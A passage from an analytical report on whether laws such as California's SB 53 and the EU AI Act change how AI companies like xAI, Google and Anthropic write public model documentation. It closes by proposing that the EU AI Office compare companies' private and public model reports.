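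Comparing companies doesn't show a clear effect of SB 53 either. Between the two editions, the scores of the five American companies fell by an average of 0.08 points, while those of the three Chinese companies fell by 0.30. This would be consistent with SB 53 helping if the law mattered less to developers in China. But the American average includes a rise of 0.22 at Meta and a fall of 0.52 at xAI, although both faced the same new law.

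December 2025 may not be a true "before", because xAI may already have been writing for the EU's regulator when California's law took effect. xAI published its Grok 4 card in August 2025, the month when the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect, and mentioned European customers in it. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, still had no card, according to the July 2026 study of child safety. That fits the idea that xAI documents the models that laws cover, but the company could also consider an image generator less important.

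Staffing is at least as plausible an explanation as the law. FLI found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and a company without one would struggle to write a detailed card for any reader, especially when it releases models quickly. SB 53's ban on false statements could also make the reporting duty less effective, because a brief report carries less legal risk for the company.

A public grade can also fail to reflect the main effect of a new law. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly concern confidential disclosure. If xAI began sending California its confidential summaries of internal risks in 2026, officials could have learned much more about the company while its public grade fell.

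### How far the evidence isolates the reader

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reader. The results from 2024 come closest, because the indicators stayed the same and only a few months passed. However, the change in those months was that somebody asked the companies for particular facts. A detailed request seems to change public reporting more reliably than the reader's identity does. Google's answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's account of enforcement are consistent with this.

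The evidence about customers is weaker, since the apparent effect is largest for training data and computing power and disappears for risks. The xAI case doesn't show even which direction an effect would run. Anthropic keeps separate voluntary and compliance frameworks, which is clearer evidence that a regulator can influence a text, although the threat of penalties could matter more there than the regulator's need for information.

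The EU's AI Office could run a much better test. Signatories of the Code send it a full Model Report for each model that the Act classes as having systemic risk, and some also publish a summary. Comparing the two would hold the company, the model and the date constant. The Office could count how often a test result, a limitation or a disagreement with an outside evaluator appears only in the private version, without revealing their contents. It would still have to separate the company's choices from the Code's rules on what each version must contain.
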